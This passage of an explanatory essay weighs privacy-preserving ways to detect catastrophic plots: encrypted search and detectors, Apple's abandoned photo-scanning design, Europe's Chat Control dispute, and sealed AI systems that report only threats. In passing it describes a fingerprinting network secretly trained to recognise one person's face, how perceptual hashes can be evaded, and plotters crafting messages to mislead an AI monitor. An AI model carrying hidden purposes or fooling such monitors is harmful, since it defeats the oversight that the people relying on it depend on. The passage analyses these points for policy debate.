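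Answers become less accurate as ε gets smaller. Suppose the police ask how many people in a town phoned a suspect last month, and the true answer is 12. Because one person can change this count by at most one, the standard method, the Laplace mechanism, adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 divided by ε. If ε is 1, the police might get an answer of 11 or 14, which is useful. If ε is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, so the answer could easily be −3 or 30.

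Ordinary differential privacy hides whether any one person is in the data, so it seems useless for finding plotters. In *Private Algorithms for the Protected in Social Network Search* (2016), Michael Kearns and colleagues address this by dividing the population into a targeted group, which gets no protection, and everyone else, who gets the full guarantee. Their search starts from known members of the targeted group and ranks other people by how closely they are connected to those members. It adds noise to the ranking, and investigators check whether the people near the top belong to the group. When they find a new member, the search continues from that person. Segal and colleagues describe the guarantee as keeping each untargeted person's direct contacts private.

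The noise makes the search less efficient. Investigators examine some people who would otherwise have ranked lower, and reach some real members later or not at all. Kearns and colleagues tested their methods on two large social-network datasets and found them still useful. But while noise barely changes the ranking of a member with thirty links to people already in the group, it can push a member with only one link far down the list. It might have hidden a connection like Zazi's, which consisted of emails to a single al-Qaeda address.

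The examinations are a bigger difficulty, because investigators still have to find out who is a member, perhaps by surveillance or background checks. The guarantee covers only what the search results reveal about bystanders. Someone the police investigate and clear has lost some privacy to the police, even if nobody else can tell. The method also assumes that an examination gives the right answer, but a careful plotter may pass one.

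### Computing on encrypted messages

Matching phone numbers is simple. Judging whether a message describes a plot is much harder, but in principle homomorphic encryption makes even that possible without reading the message. It lets someone compute on encrypted data without the key. The result is also encrypted, and whoever has the key can decrypt it.

The Paillier scheme, for example, lets someone add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a version small enough to check with a calculator, 2 can be encrypted as 158 and 3 as 28. Someone without the key multiplies 158 by 28, divides by 225 and keeps the remainder, which is 149. The holder of the key decrypts 149 and gets 5. Fully homomorphic encryption allows both addition and multiplication, and by combining enough of these operations a computer can carry out any calculation on encrypted data, including running a neural network.

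This does not immediately help the police. If people encrypt their messages with their own keys, a police computer could run a detector on them, but only the senders could read the results. If the police had the keys to read the results, they could also read the messages.

In a 2017 blog post, *Safe Crime Detection*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask proposed encrypting the detector instead of the messages. The authority trains a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, encrypts the weights with its own key and sends them to everyone's devices. Each device adds up the encrypted weights of the words in a message and sends back the encrypted score. Only the authority can decrypt the score, and it never receives the message. Users can't read the weights, so criminals can't learn from them which words to avoid. Trask built a working prototype with Paillier encryption, using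 spam as a stand-in for crime.

The design's main advantage is that nobody outside the authority can see the weights, but this secrecy also lets a dishonest authority misuse them. It could give the first word on its list a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, the third 4, the fourth 8 and so on. If the device counts each word at most once, the score then shows exactly which of the words the message contains. A single Paillier score with a typical key can cover about 2,000 words. The authority would receive something close to the full message, even though the device had followed the protocol. To prevent this, someone independent would have to inspect the weights before the authority encrypted them, and users would need a way to confirm that their devices used those weights.

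Encryption also doesn't change how often the detector raises false alarms. Finding plotters would be harder than detecting spam, the example Trask chose, because engineers have millions of examples of spam to learn from.

More capable detectors are possible but slow. In 2025 Moon and colleagues presented THOR, which runs the language model BERT-base entirely on encrypted text. THOR took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to handle 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. The same processor would need a small fraction of a second without encryption. BERT-base dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, so a system that could interpret the technical content of a long conversation would need far more computation.

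At that speed, checking one short message a day from each of 100 million people would keep almost 700,000 processors busy around the clock. A system a hundred times faster would need about 7,000, which a rich government could afford. So cost may not protect the public from mass screening for long, at least if the detector is small. For now, homomorphic encryption is far more practical for rechecking a few thousand messages than for screening all of them.

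### The lattice results of November 2026

The security of most homomorphic encryption depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Someone chooses a secret list of numbers and publishes many sums of them, each with different weights and a small random error. Anyone could recover the secret with school algebra if the sums were exact, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it when they contain errors. Because plain LWE needs very large keys, designers usually choose a more compact variant, Ring-LWE, which arranges the numbers into polynomials. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024) reports that most public software libraries for homomorphic encryption use Ring-LWE.

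On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an algorithm, discovered by an AI model, that exploits this structure. It would run on a quantum computer and applies to polynomials from power-of-two cyclotomic rings, which *Fast Multiplication and the PLWE-RLWE Equivalence for an Infinite Family* (2024) identifies as the usual choice for such schemes. The result therefore bears on the assumption behind most homomorphic encryption. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), just before the paper came out, that Ring-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers.

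The attack does not break any system in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American cryptographic standards built on similar structures, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is well beyond any existing quantum computer.

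Under this attack, security grows much more slowly with the degree of the polynomials than cryptographers had expected. CIRG gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(poly(k) × log n), where n is the degree and k, the rank, is the number of polynomial components. If the running time is written as a power of 2 and the rank is fixed, the exponent grows only with the square of log n. Cryptographers had expected it to grow about in proportion to n. Doubling the degree from 4,096 to 8,192 therefore adds only about 17 per cent to the exponent, instead of roughly doubling it.

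This is more worrying for homomorphic encryption than for the standards. ML-KEM keeps its degree at 256 and gains security by raising the rank, which greatly increases the computation the attack needs. Homomorphic encryption based on Ring-LWE uses the lowest rank and relies on a high degree. An early software package described in *Encrypted statistical machine learning* (2015) had a default degree of 4,096. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later update from Aaronson, who said the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the attack scales with rank.

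That doesn't mean the attack is practical at 4,096. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the advantage appears only at extremely large degrees, and that other settings, such as the size of the errors, have an outsized effect on whether an attack succeeds. Homomorphic encryption often uses different settings from the standards, so CIRG's estimate of the work required can't be applied to it directly. Designers could also switch to lattices without the extra structure, for which Anthropic found no better attack and some new evidence of security, but this would make homomorphic encryption, which is already inefficient, even less efficient. CIRG also mentions separate, recent attacks on structured lattices that run slightly faster than expected on ordinary computers.

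The police protocols have a better-known weakness because they use ElGamal and RSA encryption, which a large quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. Someone who copied the encrypted repository of tower records now might be able to read it once such a computer exists. The chemical suppliers' method of splitting numbers into random shares doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't rely on an unsolved mathematical problem.

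### Choosing the question

All these searches need a question precise enough for a computer to answer, and before a catastrophic attack there may be no crime scenes to compare. Investigators could ask who has bought three particular chemicals from three different suppliers, but only if they have already thought of a weapon that needs those three.

A private comparison of sales records from Aum Shinrikyo's chemical suppliers with the files of the various police forces might have connected the cult's purchases to its crimes without exposing the suppliers' other customers. But the police forces could have shared much of what they knew by telephone, without any cryptography. It helps when the law, commercial secrecy or mutual distrust keeps people from sharing records, but someone still has to think of comparing them.

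The data must also exist, and a plotter who pays cash and talks to his accomplices in person leaves no records to match. Governments might respond by requiring companies to keep more records, arguing that encryption makes this harmless. That argument deserves some suspicion, because agencies that now decrypt only one number per search could later agree to decrypt all the stored numbers.

Even a correct and narrow answer may reveal a great deal. If the police compare a list containing one name with a psychiatric clinic's patient records, a match shows that the person is a patient there. If the rules permit only totals, the police can still learn about one person by asking for the total with and without that person and subtracting. Differential privacy guards against this subtraction, but only if someone limits the number of questions.

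A judge could cap the number of names, and separate agencies could each have to approve the search. They would still have to decide whether its purpose was acceptable, because the protocol could identify people who attended three political meetings as easily as people who were at three bank robberies. Secrecy can make that decision harder to check. Encryption that hides a police query from a phone company also prevents the company from objecting to it, and HuffPost warns that spy agencies could use the same cryptography to conceal what they do.

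## Can messages be checked on the device before they are encrypted?

End-to-end encryption protects a message only while it travels. The sender's phone holds the readable text before encrypting it, and the recipient's phone holds it again after decrypting it. In client-side scanning, software on one of these phones checks each readable message or picture and reports only those that meet some test. It scans everyone's messages but, in principle, collects very few of them. Engineers have developed the idea furthest for pictures of child sexual abuse, because the software can compare each picture with a list of known ones. This comparison would not work for newly written plans, because they could not already be on a list.

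### Apple's design for finding known pictures

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known abuse images while uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The plan covered stored photos rather than messages, but Apple documented it unusually well, in *CSAM Detection* (2021), and a later review of its security. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

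The phone first computes a fingerprint of each photo. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it can't match a resized copy of a picture. A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same as long as the picture looks the same. One simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. This gives 64 ones and zeros, and resizing the picture changes few of them. Apple's version, NeuralHash, used a neural network trained to give similar outputs for a photo and an edited copy, and different outputs for unrelated photos.

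The phone then compares the fingerprint with the list, without revealing the list to the user or the user's other photos to Apple. It works roughly like this:

1. Apple scrambles every fingerprint on the list with a secret key and puts the scrambled list on every phone. Nobody can read the list from the phone.
2. The phone uses the photo's fingerprint to pick one entry on the list, and combines the two to make an encryption key.
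3. It locks a small file, called a safety voucher, with that key and uploads the voucher along with the photo.
4. If the photo's fingerprint is the one in that entry, Apple can recreate the key from its own secret and open the voucher. Otherwise it can't. The phone never learns which of these happened.

Opening a voucher still doesn't show Apple anything about the photo. The voucher contains a low-resolution copy, encrypted a second time, and one share of the key needed to decrypt it. Each share is like a point on a curve, and the key is the place where the curve crosses the axis. If the curve were a straight line, two points would be enough to find the crossing. Apple used a more complicated curve and planned to set the number of points needed at about 30. Apple could not read any of the copies until an account had that many matches. An employee would then look at the matching copies and,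 if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which handles such reports in the United States.

The 30-match threshold greatly reduces false alarms. Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million innocent photos and found three false matches, but assumed a rate of one in a million to be safe. At that rate, someone with 10,000 photos has about a 1 per cent chance of at least one false match. Someone with a million photos should expect one false match, but has less than a one in 10^32 chance of reaching 30 if the errors are independent. They are not quite independent, because people take many photos of the same scene. Apple made the weaker claim that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year.

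In theory, checking photos on the device is close to Garfinkel's sniffing dog. The system inspects every photo, and a person looks at one only when it almost certainly contains what the system is searching for.

### Why Apple withdrew it

Privacy groups and security researchers objected within days. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from iPhone software and produced two quite different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that a second, secret fingerprint check on its servers would catch such forgeries. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, when it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos.

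Apple gave its fullest explanation for dropping the scanning in a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted it restored. Erik Neuenschwander, who ran Apple's work on user privacy, wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would create new weaknesses for thieves to exploit, and that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". In 2021 Apple had answered that worry by promising to refuse any government request to add other pictures to the list, but by 2023 it no longer relied on that promise.

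### "Bugs in our Pockets" and the reply from GCHQ

Hal Abelson, Bruce Schneier and 12 other computer scientists made the general case against client-side scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021). They argued that it is a form of bulk surveillance wherever the computation takes place, because it examines the private data of whole populations without a warrant. They also argued that only policy would restrict a scanner to abuse images, since the operator could add any picture to the secret list of images it searches for, and a software update could extend the scanning to text or speech.

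The third objection concerned security. Every offender would have a copy of the scanner and could test pictures on it until one got through. Other attackers could send innocent-looking pictures that trigger false matches, to frame someone or overwhelm the reviewers.

Later experiments supported much of this. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022), Shubham Jain and colleagues tested several perceptual hashes and found that they could slightly alter more than 99.9 per cent of pictures to avoid a match while keeping the content recognisable. In *Deep Perceptual Hashing Algorithms with Hidden Dual Purpose* (2023), Jain and colleagues trained a fingerprinting network to secretly recognise one chosen person's face as well. It recognised that person about two-thirds of the time and still matched images normally. An inspector who checked the list of pictures but not the network could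 therefore miss the second purpose.

The best-known reply came from Ian Levy, then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, its parent agency. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), they complained that the debate treated scanning as one technology with one set of risks. They divided online child abuse into types of harm and considered what might work against each. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of these situations. For example, several child-protection groups in different countries could compile the list of images to scan for, and outsiders could audit it, to stop a government from adding other pictures.

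This safeguard protects well against secret changes to the list. Apple had planned something similar, using only fingerprints supplied by at least two organisations under different governments. The safeguard protects less well against a law that openly requires a longer list. It also does little to prevent evasion, although a scanner that offenders can evade may still catch the many who don't try.

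To address grooming, where an adult approaches a child in order to abuse them, Levy and Robinson proposed a language model that runs entirely on the child's phone. If a conversation seems to be becoming dangerous, the software warns the child and encourages them to report it, so a moderator sees the messages only if the child agrees. This avoids most of the objections to scanning, but it depends on a potential victim taking part in the conversation, and two plotters writing to each other would not want the warning.

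### How often the scanners are wrong

When the European Commission proposed a permanent law on scanning in 2022, its impact assessment included error rates for three kinds of detection. These rates came largely from the organisations that make or use the detection tools.

| What the software looks for | Tool | Published figure | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash | At most 1 in 50 billion | Chance that an innocent image matches |
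| New abuse images | A classifier from the charity Thorn | 99.9% | Share of flagged images that really showed abuse, at a setting that found 80% of the abuse images in the test |
| Grooming | Microsoft's text classifier | 88% | Share of flagged conversations that human reviewers did not rule out |

The figure for known images measures how often innocent images are wrongly flagged. The other two measure the share of flags that were correct, which depends on how common the material is in what the software scans. If half the images in Thorn's test showed abuse, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.08 per cent of the innocent ones. At that rate, only about 9 per cent of its flags would be correct if it scanned private photos of which one in 10,000 showed abuse.

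The first figure also deserves some caution. Apple's test of its own hash produced false matches at about 1,500 times the rate quoted for PhotoDNA. Different hashes and lists might explain the gap, but few outsiders have been able to check either rate. Even Apple's rate is extremely low, and a reviewer can usually tell whether a match is correct by looking at the picture.

The Brussels Times' *End of 'Chat Control'?* (2026) reports that experts found no existing technology able to detect these images without "unacceptably high" error rates. That seems right for software that classifies new images, but too sweeping for software that matches known ones.

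The share of reports that police find irrelevant can differ from the error rate that the software's makers measure. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,000 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found that nearly half described nothing criminal under German law. That figure shows how much irrelevant private material reached the police, though not all of it reflects software errors, since some reports were presumably correct matches to pictures that are legal in Germany.

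New images are hard to classify partly because the same picture can be innocent or criminal depending on why someone took it. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's classifier flagged the pictures, a human reviewer misjudged them, Google closed his account and the police investigated him. The police cleared him, but the *New York Times* reported in 2022 that Google still refused to restore the account. Language depends on context even more than pictures do, which helps explain why the figure for grooming is the worst of the three.

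### Europe's argument over Chat Control

The EU has been arguing since May 2022 about how far companies should search private messages for child abuse. The Commission's first proposal for a permanent regulation, which critics call Chat Control, would have extended the search to end-to-end encrypted messages through client-side scanning. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament rejected this, and the member governments eventually did too.

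Meanwhile, a temporary law let companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages. Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies doing so. Parliament voted by 311 to 228 on 26 March 2026 not to extend the law, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, and it lapsed on 3 April. The governments sent it back to Parliament in July. Members again voted against it, by 314 to 276, but at that stage opponents needed an absolute majority of 361 to stop it, as TechSpot's *The EU just revived a law that lets Meta and Google scan* explains. Parliament's amendments excluded end-to-end encrypted messages.

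The governments approved the amended text on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). France voted in favour but objected to the exclusion of encrypted messages, calling its wording "very broad". The law runs until 3 April 2028.

The EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) deals with searching text mainly in its preamble, where the legislators accept that voluntary scanning interferes with every user's privacy. They say that companies should not scan text systematically except to detect patterns pointing to concrete reasons for suspicion, and that the software should not be able to deduce what a conversation is about. Suspicions of grooming should rest on objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement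 of a child. Companies should also publish how often each technology is wrong, which ought to produce better figures than those of 2022.

These limits would be very hard to apply to attack plans. Software can often check the age gap between two users without understanding what they say. No comparable fact distinguishes two people planning an attack from two friends planning a holiday, so software looking for plots would have to work out what the conversation was about, which the preamble rules out.

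Encryption was not quite settled in the negotiations over the permanent law. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community, describes encrypted content as provisionally out of scope. But the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note of 22 June, describes encrypted communications as within the law's scope, though nothing in the law obliges companies to decrypt them or weakens encryption. The difference matters because a company with no duty to decrypt messages might still choose to check them on the phone. According to Reuter, a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chaired the governments' side, would have removed the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow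 client-side scanning.

The main dispute was over whose unencrypted messages companies may search, and on whose authority. By June, neither side's position included general orders to search everybody's messages, according to a second note from the Council of the EU. But the governments wanted to make voluntary scanning permanent, and at least nine of them wanted it to cover known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in the anoni.net overview. Parliament wanted to limit searches to specific users and known images, and to require a judge's approval. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiated for the Greens, told Rudl that the courts would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance.

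The child-protection case for scanning is serious. The anoni.net overview reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down abuse images, considers matching known abuse images effective and compatible with privacy. Parliament's version would find only people the authorities had some reason to search, whereas voluntary scanning can uncover offenders nobody suspected.

Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a round of talks at the end of September failed over the scanning of private chats. On 1 December the campaigner and former MEP Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, publicised an open letter from nearly 600 security and privacy scientists urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The governments' ambassadors met the next day to prepare for what was supposed to be the final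 negotiation on 8 December. Lekander (2026) reported on 9 December, in *EU’s Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*, that the talks had ended without agreement. The interim law therefore remains in force and still excludes encrypted messages.

The United States is considering a less direct approach. The STOP CSAM Act would make it easier for victims to sue technology companies, and critics fear this would push companies to weaken encryption or bypass it by scanning messages. In July, Senator Josh Hawley had the act added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. On 4 December, Mullin (2026) wrote in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote* that Congress was likely to vote on the final defence bill the following week.

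### Looking for a plan instead of a picture

Matching known files is the part of this technology that would be easiest to adapt to detecting catastrophic plans. Technology companies already share fingerprints of terrorist propaganda, and a phone could check for a bomb-making manual much as Apple's design checked for abuse images. But finding a manual would be weaker evidence of wrongdoing. Possessing an abuse image is a crime almost everywhere, and hardly anyone has an innocent reason to keep 30 of them, while students, journalists and novelists all have reasons to keep a manual or a paper on nerve agents. Matching might work better for a stolen weapon design that almost nobody should have, but someone would first have to know that the design existed and add it to the list.

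A new plan in ordinary language wouldn't match any listed fingerprint, so the phone would have to interpret every message. This is technically possible, since modern phones can run small language models, but it would remove most of what made Apple's design narrow. Independent groups can confirm that two lists of fingerprints agree, but they have no equivalent way to confirm that a model flags plots and not, say, plans for an illegal strike, because the criteria it applies are spread across millions or billions of numerical weights. Jain's hidden face recogniser is a small example of this difficulty.

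The threshold would also help much less. Someone's photos are extremely unlikely to produce thirty false matches by chance, but a thriller writer could send thirty alarming messages for the same innocent reason.

False alarms would also expose much more of an innocent person's life when the system scans messages instead of images. An Apple reviewer could check a match from a few low-resolution copies of the images, but a reviewer with one ambiguous message about fertiliser would need to read the messages around it, and perhaps the person's other conversations.

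Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can require a company to use approved technology to find child abuse material in public or private messages. For terrorist material, the power covers only public communications.

Scanning messages for plots could still find some people. NCMEC received more than 20 million reports in 2024, mostly from companies that scan their own servers, so a great many people share abuse images without taking simple precautions. Some plotters are careless too, and a decent language model on Najibullah Zazi's phone might well have flagged his email about explosives. But scanning works against abuse images because a large number of offenders, many of them careless, keep exchanging the same pictures. A careful plotter could use a phone without the scanner, or put the plan in a password-protected file before attaching it to a message.

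## Could an AI read everything and report only threats?

The photo scanners that companies run are good at recognising known pictures, but finding a new plot requires understanding what people are talking about, which a modern language model can often do. In principle, an AI inside a sealed system could read a great deal about everyone, and people outside would see only its rare reports of serious threats.

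The idea predates the AI that might make it work. In 2002 the US government proposed Total Information Awareness, a military research programme to search for terrorists in combined bank, tax, medical, travel and telephone records. According to *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (Müller 2009), a presentation that year described the programme's goal as to "read everything without reading everything". President Bush cancelled the programme in 2003 after heavy public criticism, but a classified annex to the cancellation order allowed parts of the work to continue.

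### Revealing more as suspicion grows

In *Privacy-Preserving Surveillance Using Databases from Daily Life*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2005) proposed selective revelation as a way to search such databases without exposing the people in them. Investigators begin with anonymous data and see more only as the evidence grows. She modelled it on the search warrant. To get one, a police officer takes an informant's facts to a judge, who asks how the informant knows them and whether he is believable. In Sweeney's system, an algorithm replaces the officer and databases replace the informant. A policy written in advance and agreements with the organisations that supplied the data replace the judge.

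| What the algorithm has found | What the agency may see |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Anonymous data |
| Unusual activity | Data without names, though not provably anonymous |
| Suspicious activity | Identifiable data |
| A suspected problem | Readily identifiable data |
| A detected problem | Explicitly identified people |

Sweeney built a version to detect bioterrorism. Hospitals, doctors and laboratories sent anonymised records to a public health agency, where an algorithm looked for an unusual number of respiratory cases. If it found one, the system automatically released data that was less anonymised. If further evidence pointed to an outbreak, the system released the patients' identities, as public health law allowed.

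This method works for outbreaks because they raise the totals. If a city's hospitals normally see 40 such patients a day and suddenly see 90, the agency knows something is wrong without knowing who the patients are. One person planning an attack barely changes any total, so software looking for plotters has to examine individuals from the start. Messages are also much harder to anonymise than diagnoses, because they contain names and details of people's lives.

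Sweeney valued the automatic policy as an impartial check on fishing expeditions. But a judge might notice that a threshold was set badly, while the policy would apply it to everyone.

### The five parts of structured transparency

Andrew Trask, who designed the encrypted crime detector, later worked with Ben Garfinkel and others on a more general account, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines structured transparency as an information flow that follows agreed rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. It divides the problem into five parts and illustrates each with the example of a letter. The last column of the table applies these parts to an AI that looks for plots.

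| Part | What it requires | In a letter | In an AI that looks for plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the information can't see it | The envelope | No employee can open the records the AI reads |
| Output privacy | Recipients can't use the result to infer other private facts | The writer leaves out sensitive details | A report doesn't give away what else the AI read |
| Input verification | Recipients can check where the information came from | The signature | Nobody can frame a person by inserting forged messages |
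| Output verification | Others can check that the processing followed the rules | The wax seal | An auditor can confirm that the AI ran only the approved search |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the agreed use without authority | A safe with a combination lock | Adding a new kind of threat takes the consent of several parties |

Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles. Anyone who receives a copy of some data can use it for other purposes. Facts tend to come in bundles, so a driving licence that proves someone's age also reveals their address. And an overseer who has to see all the data could misuse it too. They think cryptography can greatly reduce the last two problems, for example by letting an auditor test a system without seeing the data inside. They don't expect a complete solution to copying.

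Encrypted computation is still far too slow to run a capable language model on everyone's messages, so a system built today would have to rely on secure hardware and trustworthy staff for much of its input privacy. That would make it easier to abuse than the table suggests.

The framework also leaves open which uses of data are good. Trask and colleagues point out that someone could analyse people's online activity with perfect privacy and use the results to manipulate them. They advise asking "ideal for whom?" about any supposedly ideal flow of information.

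### One alert from beginning to end

*Security without Dystopia*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, sketches how structured transparency might apply to hijackings, bombings and bioterrorism. AI systems inside a security boundary read rich data and follow any clue, but can report only specific "threat-identifiers". Investigators may then ask a limited number of questions about the case. Strong evidence allows wider access, which Drexler compares to issuing a subpoena.

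Drexler does not specify the categories, the number of questions or who holds the keys, so the details of this example are invented.

1. The AI can read company records, purchases, travel bookings and unencrypted messages. It finds that two men have used three new companies to buy the ingredients of a toxic chemical from different suppliers. Their messages mention a crowded building and a date.
2. The system permits eight kinds of report. The AI sends the one for a possible chemical attack, with a confidence level and a case number. The report contains no names and no messages.
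3. An investigator may ask 20 questions about the case. She asks whether either man has a job or licence that would explain the purchases, and the system answers no. She asks whether the date is less than a month away, and it answers yes. If she asked how the men vote, it would refuse.
4. She takes the answers to a judge and an independent inspector, who hold separate keys. Both agree to unlock the case. The system releases the men's names and addresses, the purchase records and the messages about the building. It withholds one man's medical records and his messages to his wife.
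5. The police begin ordinary surveillance. The inspector keeps a log of every question.

If the men had turned out to run a pest-control business, the investigator could have closed the case at the third step without learning who they were. This improves on the second looks considered earlier, in which an official opens the records of everyone the software flags. Even if the AI raised 1,000 false alarms, investigators might dismiss most of them without seeing a name.

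That depends on the system answering correctly. The AI that raised the alarm also answers the questions, so it may repeat its mistake. An investigator who read the messages might realise that the men were writing a screenplay, but the system doesn't let her read them at this stage.

A limit on questions also protects the population much better than it protects any one person. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of people who fit a description, so 20 well-chosen questions can narrow 100 million people to about 95, and 27 are enough to single out anybody. Investigators with 20 questions per case couldn't compile files on millions of people, but they could find out whether one journalist had met one official. Only a filter on which questions they can ask would prevent that, and somebody has to control both the filter and the list of threats the AI looks for.

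Drexler accepts that a larger system would be harder to build and offer more ways to attack it. A store of a whole country's records would be a very attractive target for foreign spies. Plotters could also write messages designed to mislead the AI, as people already do with chatbots. The system could not read end-to-end encrypted messages unless software on people's phones passed them on.

### Cameras that see only heat

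Another way to keep a detector narrow is to limit the data it receives. *Narrow surveillance* (Wiewiura and Nielsen, 2026) describes an AI camera system on the harbour front of a large Scandinavian city, designed to detect people falling into the water. The project team tried to protect privacy through technical choices such as thermal imaging, which records heat instead of ordinary pictures.

Harbour surveillance gives an idea of how such a system can work. In *Supervised versus Self-supervised Assistant for Surveillance of Harbor Fronts*, Liu, Philipsen and Moeslund (2021) compared two ways of detecting people close to the water's edge to give lifeguards an early warning. One used software trained to recognise a human figure within a marked area. Neither method requires knowing who the person is.

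Wiewiura and Nielsen draw three criteria from their case. The system should not identify anyone, it should serve a limited purpose, and its interests should align with those of the people it watches. The first criterion protects against a risk that remains in Drexler's design, where a corrupt official could change the sealed AI's rules and obtain messages it had already read. If a camera never records faces, an official can't recover them by changing the rules later.

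Sensors can reveal more than people assume. Todt and Kablo (2026) put 172 people in a mock smart city with six kinds of sensor and asked what they thought each could reveal. The participants knew that video could identify them, but substantially underestimated thermal imaging, radar and several other sensors. A thermal camera's pictures can look vague and still reveal private information, so someone has to test what software can extract from them.

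The harbour design would be hard to adapt to detecting catastrophic plans. Falls into water look much alike, but two plots may have nothing visible in common. A detector without data on what people buy or write has little chance of recognising either plot. The third criterion also fails, because a plotter will try hard to avoid detection, while a drowning person wants to be seen.

### Does it count if only a machine reads?

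Drexler's AI would read everyone's available messages, but people would read hardly any. Whether that counts as reading everyone's communications depends on why reading them is wrong.

The American judge Richard Posner gave the most direct defence of machine reading in 2005, during the controversy over the NSA's warrantless surveillance. Müller quotes him as saying that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy". Charles Fried, a former US solicitor general, asked whether impersonal screening by a computer truly violates anyone's privacy. This argument has some merit. A phone company's computer processes every call to print the bills, and it would be silly for customers to feel spied on by it, because a computer can't be amused by their private lives or gossip about them.

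Müller's reply takes the form of a dilemma:

1. A machine that analyses people's data either understands the data or does not.
2. If it understands them, it has breached their privacy.
3. If it doesn't, a human being has to complete the analysis, and that breaches their privacy.
4. Either way, the analysis breaches privacy.

Müller thought that the computers of 2007 did not understand anything, so his case against the surveillance of the time rested on the third step. He concluded that the law should treat all such analysis like any other access to private information, which would rule it out for whole populations. But if a human examines only the people whom the software flags, the third step shows a loss of privacy only for them. Müller needs the second step to extend his conclusion to the millions of people whom the software passes over.

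Language models have made the second step much more important. They can summarise a quarrel between a husband and wife and say who seems to be lying, though philosophers still disagree about whether the models understand anything. Müller defined privacy as a matter of access by other persons and said a breach requires that "someone" understand the information, but it is not obvious that a language model counts as someone.

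Chopra and White avoid this puzzle in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* They argue that what matters is what the reader is able and empowered to do, not whether it is a machine. This seems the better test. A billing computer can only charge for a call, but an AI that can send the police to someone's door has some of the power that makes people fear a human spy, even if it has no inner life.

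By that test, Drexler's restrictions matter a great deal, because an AI limited to eight kinds of report can do far less with a message than an official who holds a copy. But the operator can remove the restrictions later, and the AI's abilities will remain. Müller's *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) adds that existing privacy protections are less effective because it is difficult to see how AI systems work. It is hard to promise people that a system will ignore their politics if nobody can fully explain what it takes into account.

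Sealing the AI so that it reports only threats would prevent much of the embarrassment and gossip that come with human readers. It would do less to limit the power that comes from searching everyone. The European Court of Human Rights already counts interception itself as an interference with privacy.

### Whether people would still speak freely

Surveillance can harm people even if nobody misuses it, because those who feel watched may avoid lawful subjects. If they objected only to being watched by humans, a sealed AI would largely solve this problem.

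For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues ran a six-week experiment with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Every three days, each participant received a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. A random 70 per cent of these mentioned the automated collection of personal data. For example, one version of an article covered a new abortion ban in some American states, and the version that mentioned data collection covered women who deleted period-tracking apps for fear that the data could expose them.

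After reading about data collection, participants' comfort with sharing an opinion on the topic fell by an average of 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of being comfortable searching for information fell by 13 per cent, and their odds of being comfortable answering a personal question fell by 23 per cent. These effects are modest, but the reminders were also mild, raising participants' sense of being watched by only a few hundredths of a point from an already high level.

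The experiment did not compare software with human watchers. The articles may also have frightened readers by describing what could happen to people's data. A system that reported only mass-casualty plots might cause less worry. People who saw more reminders overall were not clearly more inhibited than those who saw fewer, so the study provides little evidence about lasting effects.

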